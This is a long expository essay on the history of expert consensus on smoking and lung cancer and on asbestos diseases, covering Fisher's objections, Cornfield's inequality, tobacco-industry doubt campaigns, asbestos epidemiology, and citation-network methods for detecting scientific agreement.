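Fisher wrote in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958) that Doll and Hill had made a good case for further investigation, but he complained that later studies had merely repeated the same kind of evidence. He also strongly disliked the plans to warn the public, and when the British Medical Journal called in 1957 for a publicity campaign against smoking, he wrote to object. In his letters, reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he feared that "a catastrophic and complacent howler" would discredit statistics.

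Fisher started from the general point that when A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. For example, Britain had more divorces in years when it imported more apples. A researcher who assigns A at random can rule out the last two, because only chance then decides who gets A. Nobody could make a thousand teenagers smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke at all, so Fisher considered all three possibilities open for smoking.

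One alternative explanation was that early cancer causes smoking. Fisher suggested that a slight inflammation in the lungs might lead people to seek comfort in cigarettes years before anyone found a tumour. The timing makes this unlikely, because he was thinking of cancer developing over only about fifteen years, and many patients had smoked for much longer.

Fisher thought a common cause was more likely, and his main candidate was the genotype, the genes a person inherits. To find out whether genes influence smoking, he compared identical twins, who have the same genes, with non-identical twins. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) used records of male twins from three German cities. Seven weeks later, *Cancer and Smoking* (Fisher, 1958) added pairs, mostly female, from Eliot Slater of the Maudsley Hospital in London.

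| | Pairs | Pairs with clearly different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German identical twins | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German non-identical twins | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Slater's identical twins | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Slater's non-identical twins | 18 | 9 (50%) |

Of Slater's identical twins, 27 pairs had grown up apart. Only 4 of those pairs had different smoking habits, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who grew up together, which suggests that identical twins don't smoke alike just because they copy each other.

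The samples were small, but they provided reasonable evidence that genes affect whether and what people smoke. Fisher had no similar evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer. He thought it likely because genetically different strains of mice almost always differ in how often they get cancer and which types. He did not work out how large the effect of the genes would have to be.

Fisher also accepted that genes could not explain why lung cancer had become more common over time. He suggested the growth of cities as one cause, since townspeople got more lung cancer than country people who smoked the same amount. He thought smoking could not be the explanation, because it had increased much more among women than among men, while lung cancer had risen faster in men. But women had started from a much lower level of smoking. In 1955 about two-thirds of American women had never smoked, compared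 with less than a quarter of men. Lung cancer also takes a long time to develop, so many of the women who had recently taken up smoking would not have fallen ill yet.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Six American researchers answered the arguments against a causal link one at a time in *Smoking and Lung Cancer: Recent Evidence and a Discussion of Some Questions* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 1959). They were not neutral, since they included Cuyler Hammond, who had run the American Cancer Society's cohort study, and Ernst Wynder, who had painted tar on mice.

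Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues could not rule out Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, but they calculated how much more common the gene would have to be among smokers than nonsmokers to explain the whole association.

Suppose that smoking is harmless. People who carry the gene get lung cancer at a rate a, and everyone else gets it at a lower rate b. A share p₁ of smokers carry the gene, and a share p₀ of non-smokers. The relative risk for smokers is then

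R = [p₁a + (1 − p₁)b] ÷ [p₀a + (1 − p₀)b].

This is largest when b is zero, which means that nobody without the gene ever gets lung cancer. In that case a cancels out and R equals p₁ ÷ p₀. If some people without the gene also get lung cancer, the rates in the two groups move closer together and R is smaller. Therefore

p₁ ÷ p₀ ≥ R.

A confounder alone can produce a relative risk of R only if it is at least R times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

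The review used a relative risk of about 9. To explain the association, a gene carried by 10% of non-smokers would have to be carried by at least 90% of smokers. A gene carried by more than about 11% of non-smokers could not explain it, however dangerous the gene was, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it.

Even a gene that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry could fully explain smokers' higher risk of lung cancer only if it were the sole cause of the disease. If carriers had 20 times the risk of non-carriers, the relative risk for smokers would be (0.9 × 20 + 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.9), or about 6.

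Heavy smokers' risk of lung cancer is even harder to explain by a gene. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that the review put their relative risk at about 60. The gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers, so at most 1 non-smoker in 60 could carry it.

Fisher said that the higher risk of heavy smokers and the lower risk of people who quit were "only reiteration of the main association". He had a point, because a gene that makes people smoke could also make them smoke more and find it harder to stop. But to explain both patterns, the gene would have to be more common at each higher level of smoking and much rarer among people who had quit.

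A hidden cause must also raise the risk of cancer at least R times, because the smokers' rate can't be higher than a and the non-smokers' rate can't be lower than b. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) combines the two conditions into a stricter limit, using Hammond and Horn's relative risk of 10.73. Suppose a gene is 10.73 times as common among smokers and also multiplies the risk of cancer by 10.73. The largest relative risk it can produce is

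(10.73 × 10.73) ÷ (10.73 + 10.73 − 1) = 5.63.

Smoking itself would still have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91 (10.73 ÷ 5.63). If a gene's two ratios were equal, each would have to be about 21 for the gene to explain the whole association.

The inequality shows how extreme such a gene would have to be, but does not rule it out. The critics had no candidate gene. Cornfield's group wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested", in a passage quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021).

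Geneticists have since found that variants in a region of chromosome 15 affect how people smoke and also directly affect their risk of lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) reports that, among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of the variant have 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. One copy makes a difference of about 30%, according to *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026). So Fisher was right that a gene can affect both smoking and lung cancer. But a gene that raises the risk 1.7 times can't produce a relative risk above 1.7, even if every smoker has it and no non-smoker does.

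### Fisher's point about inhaling

Fisher based his other main objection on an anomaly in Doll and Hill's 1950 study, in which smokers with lung cancer were less likely to inhale than other smokers. He thought a fair comparison, between people who smoked the same number of cigarettes, would probably show a larger gap, because heavy smokers inhaled more often than light smokers and also got more cancer.

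In *Inhaling* (1959), Fisher used counts he had obtained for each level of smoking. He calculated that if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men who inhaled would have been lung cancer patients, but the actual number was 399. He put the odds of a gap that large arising by chance at about 1 in 100. He asked whether Doll and Hill shouldn't have told the world that they had also discovered how to prevent lung cancer.

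Fisher argued that people who treat one association as causal can't ignore another from the same study. He did not really believe that inhaling protects anyone. He also accused Doll and Hill of being too embarrassed to discuss the inhaling result, which was unfair because they had published it themselves. He had better reason to complain that they left inhaling off the questionnaire they later sent to British doctors, who would have understood the question.

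More data settled the question of inhaling against Fisher. A reader's 1958 letter in The Spectator, *Lung Cancer and Smoking*, pointed out that Doll and Hill's larger 1952 study seemed to show no effect of inhaling either way. Later studies found the opposite of the 1950 result, and by 1964, as Parascandola and colleagues show, the Surgeon General's committee reported that risk rose with inhalation. Fisher had also mentioned that pipe smokers seldom inhale and get little lung cancer, as one would expect if smoke in the lungs is harmful.

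### Berkson's selection bias and the long list of diseases

Berkson suspected that the non-smokers who took part in the cohort studies were "biologically self-protective", or hardier than average.

A study could end up with unusually healthy non-smokers by accident. Suppose people who are already ill tend to ignore a questionnaire, and ill non-smokers do so more often than ill smokers. The non-smokers who reply will then die at a lower rate than the smokers at first, even if smoking is harmless. But this advantage should fade as healthy people in both groups fall ill over the years.

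Cornfield and colleagues tested the objection that selection had created the association. If it had, the death rates of smokers and non-smokers should have moved closer together as the study went on. Zwahlen reports that the association was instead stronger in the later part of the study.

Berkson also thought it suspicious that smokers died more often of so many different diseases. This could mean that smokers are less healthy for other reasons, or that something is wrong with the method.

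How specific the effect of smoking seems depends partly on how it is measured. Coronary disease accounted for more of the extra deaths among smokers than lung cancer did, but the relative risk was far higher for lung cancer. If non-smokers were merely hardier, there would be no obvious reason for them to have a much greater advantage against lung cancer than against coronary disease. Smoke also contains many harmful chemicals, so it is not surprising that it would cause several diseases.

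Berkson's doubts were more reasonable for diseases with low relative risks. Under the 1959 inequality, a confounder present in 50% of non-smokers and 85% of smokers could produce a relative risk of 1.7, the committee's figure for coronary disease, if it affected the disease strongly enough. Diet or temperament might plausibly differ that much between the two groups. The committee's caution about coronary disease was therefore easier to defend than continued doubt about lung cancer.

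### The demand for an experiment

Another common objection was that only an experiment on people can prove a cause. Fisher did not go quite this far, and said it was not the researchers' fault that they couldn't run one. He wrote that scientists have to use "sidelights" where experiments are impossible. He praised John Snow, who had used many types of inquiry to show that contaminated water spread cholera in London, before anyone knew which organism was responsible.

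By the time Fisher wrote this, the evidence on smoking had become much more like Snow's. Researchers had followed healthy people forward in time, produced tumours in mice, examined the lungs of the dead, and compared smokers with people who had quit. It was fair to say in 1952, but no longer in 1958, that everyone was repeating one kind of study. Fisher brought up the cohort study of British doctors mainly to complain that it lacked a question on inhaling.

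Each of these sources of evidence had weaknesses, and Zwahlen says that the 1959 review could not truly refute every counter-argument. But for each piece of evidence, it compared how well the causal theory and the alternatives predicted it. Zwahlen compares this to using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one theory is true divided by its probability if another is.

Suppose a result is four times as likely if smoking causes lung cancer as it is if some hidden factor does. A reader who began with even odds should now favour smoking by 4 to 1. One such result wouldn't convince a sceptic, but a second independent result of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 1, and a third raises them to 64 to 1.

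The alternative explanations also needed more and more extra assumptions. A gene might explain why smokers and non-smokers differ in their rates of lung cancer, but separate explanations were needed for why the disease had become more common and why tar caused tumours in mice. Cornfield's group admitted that they could still learn from further research. But Parascandola and colleagues quote them as saying that a rule against judging the evidence until all of it is in "would be a novel one for science".

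### The tobacco industry's campaign of doubt

Unlike Fisher and Berkson, who argued in scientific journals, the cigarette companies wanted to persuade the public. They began to organize when the mouse experiment of 1953 frightened smokers and investors. On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Proctor, the resulting plan relied on advertisements, white papers, press releases and friendly relations with science journalists. The companies could call the question controversial and ask for more research without having to show that cigarettes were safe.

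In January 1954, US tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking causes lung cancer, and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once led the organization that became the American Cancer Society. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960), a talk to a local cancer association, he said that he and his advisory board had awarded about $3.5 million in grants to independent scientists over six years. Some of this research may well have been good, but it helped the companies whatever it found, because the companies could point to it as a sign that the question was still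 open.

Meanwhile, the companies' own scientists were telling them that the evidence linked smoking to cancer. In 1953 Claude Teague of R. J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel cigarettes, wrote a confidential survey of cancer research for his managers. He told them that clinical data were confirming the link and that animal experiments seemed to show that tobacco contained carcinogens. That summer the American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was causing cancer, and the tests showed that it was the tobacco. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, also at Reynolds, called the evidence for the link "overwhelming" and the evidence against it "scant".

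These documents are the best reason to call the campaign manufactured doubt rather than honest disagreement with outside scientists. The companies told the public that the question was open while their own researchers were telling them it was mostly settled.

The campaign's effect is hard to judge. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 41% of Americans said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In 1960 only about a third of American doctors called it a major cause, but 43% of doctors smoked regularly, so they had their own reasons to resist the idea. A propaganda film that the Tobacco Institute made in 1972 provides more direct evidence. Researchers hired by the institute asked viewers whether cigarette smoking causes lung cancer, and the share who agreed fell from 74.9% before the film to 57.1% after it.

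Three scientists from British American Tobacco visited the United States in 1958 and consulted dozens of experts inside and outside the industry. All but one of the experts believed that researchers had proved the link between smoking and lung cancer.

### Dissenters and their funding

The campaign was more convincing when the companies could point to respected scientists who had real doubts, and outsiders could not easily tell how few there were. A public relations firm working for one of the companies also planted a story in the National Enquirer, a tabloid, according to *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022).

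Some dissenters took money from the tobacco industry. British manufacturers paid Fisher as a consultant, and Little worked for a committee financed by American companies. Fisher may well have been sincere. He had spent decades promoting randomized experiments and studying heredity, so it is not surprising that he objected to the lack of randomization in the smoking studies and suspected a genetic explanation.

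A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's work more carefully, especially the parts that readers have to take on trust. It is also a reason not to judge a dispute by the number of experts on each side, because a company can make a few dissenters look like half of a profession. But it does not show that an argument is wrong. Who paid Fisher had no effect on how the twins in his data smoked, and his figures on inhaling came from Doll and Hill, who confirmed them. Cornfield's algebra would have answered Fisher just as well if nobody had paid him. The same is true of arguments about AI from people paid by AI companies.

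It applies to the industry's opponents too. Robert Proctor, whose history describes the Plaza Hotel meeting, discloses in *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (Proctor, 2006) that he has been an expert witness for people suing tobacco companies. Readers may reasonably want to check his interpretations, but his motives do not change the contents of the company documents he quotes.

### Why researchers could answer the objections

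In his 1958 lecture, Fisher asked for two studies, one on inhaling and one on the genes of smokers. He said that a strong association between inhaling and lung cancer would fit the view that smoke causes the disease, which he disputed. If there was no association, or a negative one, he said people would have to give up the simple theory that smoke causes cancer by passing over the lining of the lungs.

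Berkson's theory of selection could also be proved wrong, because it implied that the gap between smokers and non-smokers would shrink with time. Fisher's gene was harder to test, since he never said how common or how dangerous it was. Cornfield's group calculated that the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link with lung cancer, and later geneticists could compare the variants they found with that minimum.

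No study could contradict the companies' call for more research. Proctor writes that they refused to admit any evidence of harm from smoking until the end of the 1990s. When smokers sued them in that decade, historians testifying for the companies argued that "honest doubts" had persisted among doctors long after the 1950s.

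## Asbestos: agreement reached disease by disease

British factory inspectors established in 1930 that asbestos dust scars the lungs, twenty years before Doll and Hill published their first study of smoking. Doctors did not agree that the dust also causes lung cancer until 1955 or later. Few connected it with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, until 1960. A different study changed medical opinion on each disease, so the asbestos consensus has no single date to compare with January 1964.

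Asbestos is a trade name for several fibrous minerals that resist heat and acid and are flexible enough to spin into cloth. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the most widely used. Crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown) belong to a different mineral group, the amphiboles.

### Scarred lungs and the regulations of 1931

Deane, a factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, and that breathing them had proved harmful. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, warns against reading too much into this report, because the inspectors mentioned asbestos only briefly, as one dusty trade among many. Before 1928 the inspectors knew of just two deaths that experts had blamed at least partly on the dust. One was the death in 1924 of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale. But Kershaw also had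 tuberculosis, which, like asbestos, scars the lungs.

In February 1928 a Glasgow hospital was treating an asbestos worker whose lungs were badly scarred, though he had no tuberculosis or other known cause of scarring. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, investigated whether other asbestos workers had the same scarring. He published his findings with Charles Price, an engineer who worked out how to control the dust, in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (Merewether and Price, 1930).

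Merewether examined 363 of the roughly 2,200 people in Britain who worked with pure or nearly pure asbestos. He left out 11 others whose earlier jobs, such as quarrying or coal mining, might have damaged their lungs.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
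| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Of the 363 workers, 95 (26%) had scarring. Merewether had deliberately picked long-serving workers, so he did not claim that a quarter of all asbestos workers had the disease. In several factories for which he had full staff numbers, 483 of the 775 workers had less than five years in the industry. Applying the rates in the table to all 775 gives about 94 cases, a little under 1 in 8. That estimate is probably too low, because all but one of the people he examined were at work that day, and anyone too breathless to work had already left.

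Merewether had no control group from outside the industry, and he recorded each worker's job history before he judged their lungs. X-rays of 133 workers gave him a partial check on his diagnoses. The amount of dust also made a large difference. Among people with 10 to 14 years in the industry, 49% of those in dustier jobs had scarring, compared with 7% of spinners and others in less dusty jobs. Merewether's expectations might explain some of these differences, but they could hardly explain a rise from 0% to 81%.

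The government acted on these findings within about a year. Six inspectors met seven representatives of asbestos firms in July 1930, and regulations followed in 1931. A committee of two inspectors and three manufacturers set its "dust datum" at the level found in a well-run spinning room, and called for precautions wherever a process produced more dust. Merewether had asked for less dust than the spinners in his survey had breathed, because many of them too had scarred lungs by about their fifteenth year of work. The datum may have allowed somewhat less dust than those spinners had breathed, but nobody had shown that this level was safe.

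Historians disagree about how much blame the officials and manufacturers deserve. Nick Wikeley, a legal historian who has studied the regulations, suggests that the firms conceded only the minimum. Bartrip finds no evidence that the firms resisted, and thinks both sides sincerely believed that ventilation would solve the problem.

In the United States, doctors surveyed an asbestos manufacturer's workers in 1932 and found dust disease in 29% of them, according to *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers*. Most of those affected had also worked with other dusts, especially coal. The doctors apparently thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis, the disease caused by silica dust.

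During the Second World War, a survey of four naval shipyards found three cases of asbestosis among the men who insulated pipes. The investigators concluded that the work was safe if dust stayed below a recommended limit. But *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that the great majority of the workers had been exposed for less than five years. Merewether had found no scarring in the 89 workers he examined with so little exposure, so the shipyards would have looked safe in 1943 even if the work was dangerous.

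### Lung cancer

Lynch and Smith (1935) described a 57-year-old man who had both asbestosis and lung cancer, and said they could find no earlier report of the cancer in an asbestos worker. A single case is weak evidence, but similar reports followed from Britain, Germany and the United States. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge estimated in 1938 that about 12% of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer. They also produced lung tumours in mice that breathed chrysotile.

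In 1943 the German government made lung cancer a compensable disease for workers with any degree of asbestosis. *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers* (Greenberg, 1999) says that German scientists had by then agreed that the link was causal. Doctors in Britain and the United States were still debating it two decades later.

Britain's factory inspectors kept a file of every recorded death with asbestosis. By 1955 it listed 365 deaths, and 65 of those people (17.8%) also had cancer of the lung or its lining (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964). That share is high, but it does not measure how common these cancers were among asbestos workers. A man with two lung diseases may have been more likely to have a post-mortem, and so to enter the file. In the 1960s, some investigators still held that such figures suggested an increase in lung cancer but did not establish it.

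Richard Doll answered this objection by starting from a defined group of workers. Doll (1955), *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers*, traced 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in exposed jobs at Turner Brothers in Rochdale, the firm that had employed Kershaw. Doll expected 15.4 deaths based on the death rates of British men generally, but 39 of the men had died. He expected 0.8 deaths from lung cancer and found 11, a ratio of about 14.

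With 0.8 deaths expected, chance alone would produce 11 or more about once in a billion times. Smoking cannot explain the excess either. In Doll and Hill's study of British doctors, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 3.5 times the rate of light smokers. Even if all the asbestos workers had smoked heavily and everyone else only lightly, smoking would therefore account for about 3.5 times the expected deaths, far short of the 14 times observed.

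Doll concluded that lung cancer was a specific hazard for heavily exposed asbestos workers. He had chosen men who had worked at least 20 years in the dustiest places, so his figures could not show the risk from lighter or shorter exposure.

### Mesothelioma

In 1960 J. C. Wagner, C. A. Sleggs and Paul Marchand described 33 people in South Africa with mesothelioma of the chest. All but one had probably been exposed to crocidolite, a type of asbestos, and many had lived near the mines without working in them. The series was striking because the tumour was so rare, but it had no control group, and plenty of people without mesothelioma in a mining district would also have been exposed to asbestos.

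*Mesothelioma of Pleura and Peritoneum Following Exposure to Asbestos* (1965) reports a case-control study that Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson ran in London, far from any mine. The pathologist Hourihane had re-examined old tissue samples at the London Hospital and confirmed mesothelioma in 83 patients, the earliest of whom died in 1917. Newhouse and Thompson obtained work and home histories for 76 of these patients, mostly from relatives, and compared them with the histories of 76 patients who had other diseases.

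Forty of the 76 mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with 9 of the 76 other patients. The odds ratio, again close to the relative risk because the disease is rare, is

(40 ÷ 36) ÷ (9 ÷ 67) = 8.3.

Nine of the 40 had never worked with asbestos. Most were women who had washed or brushed down a relative's work clothes. One was a man who, when he was a boy, had a sister who came home from a factory with dust on her clothes. She died of asbestosis in 1946, and he died of mesothelioma ten years later.

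Newhouse and Thompson then looked at the patients with no exposure at work or at home. Of the 36 with mesothelioma, 11 had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory, compared with 5 of the 67 controls. This evidence is weaker because the numbers are small and people move house. But a change in the hospital's catchment area is unlikely to explain the gap, because patients admitted in 1964, when the controls were chosen, did not differ significantly in where they lived from patients admitted in earlier decades.

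Biased recall was a risk here too, so Newhouse and Thompson used the same kind of check as Doll and Hill. They investigated people whose mesothelioma diagnosis Hourihane had rejected, and found no asbestos exposure in the 16 they traced. A local factory's staff records also confirmed that 18 of the mesothelioma patients had worked there. Another man had spent two months at an asbestos factory in 1941, but his widow had never heard of it, so relatives probably missed some exposures.

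Of 31 patients who had been exposed to asbestos through their own work, only 10 had held jobs listed in the 1931 regulations.

### The insulation workers

Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, studied people who handled asbestos on building sites, where dust levels varied from day to day. With the pathologist Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond, who had run the American Cancer Society's smoking study, he followed 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when 6.6 such deaths were expected. There were four mesotheliomas among the 255 deaths from all causes, a very high number for such a rare tumour.

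The ratio for lung cancer, about 7, was half of Doll's, but it came from a trade outside the asbestos factories. This meant that workers in shipyards, power stations and ordinary construction could also be at risk, and better ventilation in textile mills would not protect them. Selikoff and his colleagues later followed a much larger group of 17,800 insulation workers from 1967 to 1979. Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, report about four times the expected number of lung cancers in this group, and 87 mesotheliomas of the chest and 149 of the abdomen.

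### Why the cancers took so long to establish

Newhouse and Thompson's exposed patients died 16 to 55 years after first exposure, with an average of 37.5 years. At that average, someone who entered a factory in 1933, when the British regulations took effect, and later developed mesothelioma would have died around 1970. *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) put British deaths from asbestos diseases at about 3,000 a year and rising.

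Smoking also takes decades to cause cancer, but researchers had tens of millions of smokers to study. The British asbestos industry employed 4,286 people at the 1931 census, about a tenth of the number of doctors in Doll and Hill's cohort study, and most workers did not stay long. A group as small as Doll's 113 men could reveal only a very large increase in risk. If asbestos had merely doubled their risk of lung cancer, he would have expected 1.6 deaths instead of 0.8, and two or three deaths would have looked like chance.

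Mesothelioma was rare enough to go unnoticed. Gardner, Jones and colleagues (1985), in *Mesothelioma of the peritoneum during 1967-82 in England and Wales*, found only about 15 to 20 registered cases of the abdominal form a year at the start of that period. A hospital doctor might never see a case, and pathologists often disagreed about the diagnosis. Hourihane confirmed 83 of the London Hospital's diagnoses and rejected at least 17. Once pathologists could identify the tumour reliably, its rarity made the link to asbestos easier to notice, because even a few cases in one workforce were unusual enough to need explaining, whereas a lung cancer in an asbestos worker might be due to cigarettes.

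Companies also controlled much of the evidence. From 1936 several American firms, led by Johns-Manville, paid for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they owned the results and decided what to publish. Some of the mice developed lung tumours, but the companies kept this finding out of the report published in 1951. The omission mattered because researchers on smoking had spent years failing to produce lung tumours in animals that breathed smoke. In Britain, Turner Brothers' parent company tried to stop Doll from publishing the Rochdale study, but he published it anyway.

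Asbestos firms mainly tried to keep evidence from being published, whereas the tobacco companies had campaigned in public to make published evidence look doubtful. It is hard to say how many years of delay this caused. Nordmann and Sorge had already published their tumours in mice, and the German government had acted on the link, yet few doctors elsewhere followed, probably in part because of the war and the language barrier. Still, outside researchers needed company records to find out who had been exposed and when, and firms could refuse to share them. Selikoff used the membership records of the insulation workers' union instead.

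### How dangerous is chrysotile?

Merewether and Price found no sign that any one type of asbestos was more likely than another to scar the lungs. It was harder to tell whether the type mattered for mesothelioma. Wagner's patients had breathed crocidolite. So had all 17 patients from the main London factory whose materials Newhouse and Thompson could identify, although some of them had also used chrysotile and amosite. By the 1970s researchers agreed that asbestos causes mesothelioma, but they could reasonably ask how much of it was due to chrysotile.

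People who think chrysotile is much less dangerous than the amphiboles point out that its curly fibres tend to break up and clear from the lungs fairly quickly, while the amphiboles' straight fibres can remain for decades. Chrysotile miners have also had far fewer mesotheliomas than crocidolite miners exposed to similar amounts of dust. In 2000 John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton of Britain's Health and Safety Executive compared cohort studies and estimated that, for the same exposure, the risks of mesothelioma from chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite were roughly in the ratio 1:100:500. They thought the difference was smaller for lung cancer, with the amphiboles posing 10 to 50 times the risk of chrysotile.

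Their opponents object that these ratios depend on old dust measurements, which often counted all particles and not just fibres, and that any error in estimated exposure makes the ratios wrong too. They also note that commercial chrysotile often contains traces of tremolite, an amphibole, so workers rarely breathed pure chrysotile. Fibre type also doesn't explain all the differences in risk. Textile workers in South Carolina had a much higher risk of lung cancer than miners in Quebec at the same estimated exposure, although both groups handled mainly chrysotile. Fibre length may be part of the reason.

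Chrysotile can certainly cause lung cancer. Wang, Yano and colleagues (2013), in *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners*, followed 1,539 men from one mine for 26 years and found that deaths from lung cancer rose with estimated exposure. The smallest exposure that can cause mesothelioma is harder to establish. *Malignant mesothelioma following repeated exposures to cosmetic talc* asserts that every type of asbestos can cause the tumour, even after brief, low exposure, and describes 75 patients whose only known exposure to asbestos came from contaminated talc. But a case series with no comparison group cannot show how large the risk from talc was, and patients may forget or never know about other exposures.

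The two sides are often answering different questions. Chrysotile could cause mesothelioma and still be 500 times weaker than crocidolite. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies all forms of asbestos, including chrysotile, as "carcinogenic to humans", its highest category. The category reflects how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how much cancer a given dose will cause. Hodgson and Darnton's paper is therefore compatible with IARC's classification.

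Experts have agreed for decades that chrysotile is a carcinogen, but they have disagreed by a factor of ten or more about its potency, even with cohort studies and death counts. This complicates the early-phase reading of AI risk, because people may agree on whether a hazard is real long before they agree on how large it is.

The size of the risk matters greatly to a regulator choosing between a ban and an exposure limit. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned the rule in 1991. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Seeks Information to Develop TSCA Regulation for Legacy Uses* (2026), that decision discouraged the agency for decades from regulating existing chemicals. Congress strengthened the underlying law in 2016.

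In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile, including gaskets, some vehicle brakes, and the filters that chemical plants use to make chlorine. Some producers have up to 12 years to comply (Rodgers 2026, *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*). Chemical companies sued because they thought the rule went too far, while a union and public health groups sued because they thought it left gaps.

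In May 2026 the industry groups stopped arguing that the EPA had overestimated the risk of chrysotile. Linda Reinstein, who leads the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, told Rodgers this meant "the evidence is too strong to fight." She may be right, but the groups gave a more practical reason. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the affected companies already met one of the rule's requirements, so winning on this point would no longer have helped them. The groups still argued that a complete ban was more than the law required.

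The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the judges held that none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue, and that they said nothing about the science. The ban therefore stands, but it covers only continuing uses of chrysotile. The EPA says it will propose a separate rule by June 2027 for all types of asbestos already in buildings.

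## How to tell when experts agree

Doctors accepted the dangers of asbestos one disease at a time, so no single year marks their consensus. For smoking and lung cancer, the date depends on how one measures agreement, though 1964 looks like the obvious year. One can poll experts, look for agreement in their papers, or go by the findings of official panels. Panels in Britain and the United States had blamed smoking by 1957, but in 1960 most American doctors still did not call it a major cause of lung cancer.

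### Polls of doctors

The 1960 figure comes from a poll that the American Cancer Society organized. Only a third of doctors agreed that cigarette smoking should be considered "a major cause of lung cancer". Proctor takes this to mean that only a third thought the case against cigarettes had been established.

A doctor who thought smoking caused some lung cancers but city air caused most of them could still have answered no to this question. In 1954 Gallup had asked the public a question that was easier to say yes to, whether smoking was "one of the causes" of lung cancer, so the 41% who said yes do not show that the public accepted the link before doctors did.

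Doctors' own smoking habits may also indicate what they believed. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) reviewed 57 studies covering 1949 to 1984. Cigarette smoking among doctors fell from around 40% in the 1960s to less than 10% by the 1980s.

Much less data exists for the 1950s, when the main evidence was coming out. One study followed the same 45 doctors for two decades and found that 46% smoked in 1953 and 43% in 1957, a difference of about one doctor. Two researchers reported that 35% of Massachusetts doctors smoked in 1954, but their rates for individual specialties ranged from 45% in preventive medicine and public health to 82% in proctology. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every specialty, so the overall and specialty figures presumably use different definitions of a smoker. Smith warns that some surveys counted only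 cigarettes, while others included pipes and cigars.

Even accurate smoking rates would be a poor guide to what doctors believed. A doctor might accept that cigarettes cause cancer but find it too hard to stop, or have doubts and stop anyway to be safe. In 1964 an editorial in the American medical press advised doctors to try quitting once and, if they failed, to forget about it. Chest specialists had more reason than most to worry, but Smith's figures for them are late and inconsistent. A 1973 study found no smokers among lung specialists in Rhode Island, while another study of lung specialists found that between 5% and 19% smoked.

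Most practising doctors did not do research on smoking. Those who did research it had largely made up their minds by 1958, when all but one of the experts British American Tobacco consulted thought the link proven. The company's scientists had not drawn a random sample, but they had little reason to exaggerate the agreement. Their result is compatible with the 1960 poll because family doctors who had never read a cohort study had different expertise from researchers who had run one.

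Polls have another weakness even when the right people answer them. The philosopher Steve Fuller calls the agreement found in a typical poll accidental, because each person reaches the belief alone and for private reasons. Pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question the same way, and they can change how many people agree by rewording it.

### Agreement in the research literature

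We can't poll the lung cancer researchers of 1955, but we can look for signs of agreement in their papers. *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), by the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, uses citations to work out when researchers stop arguing about a claim. It starts from Bruno Latour's idea of a "black box", a claim that scientists once disputed but now use without re-examining.

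adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Collect the papers on a question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, usually by searching for key terms.
2. Link each paper to the papers it cites, which gives a network.
3. Use a computer to split the network into communities, which are groups of papers that mostly cite one another.
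4. Calculate the modularity, a number that shows how strongly the network divides into these communities.
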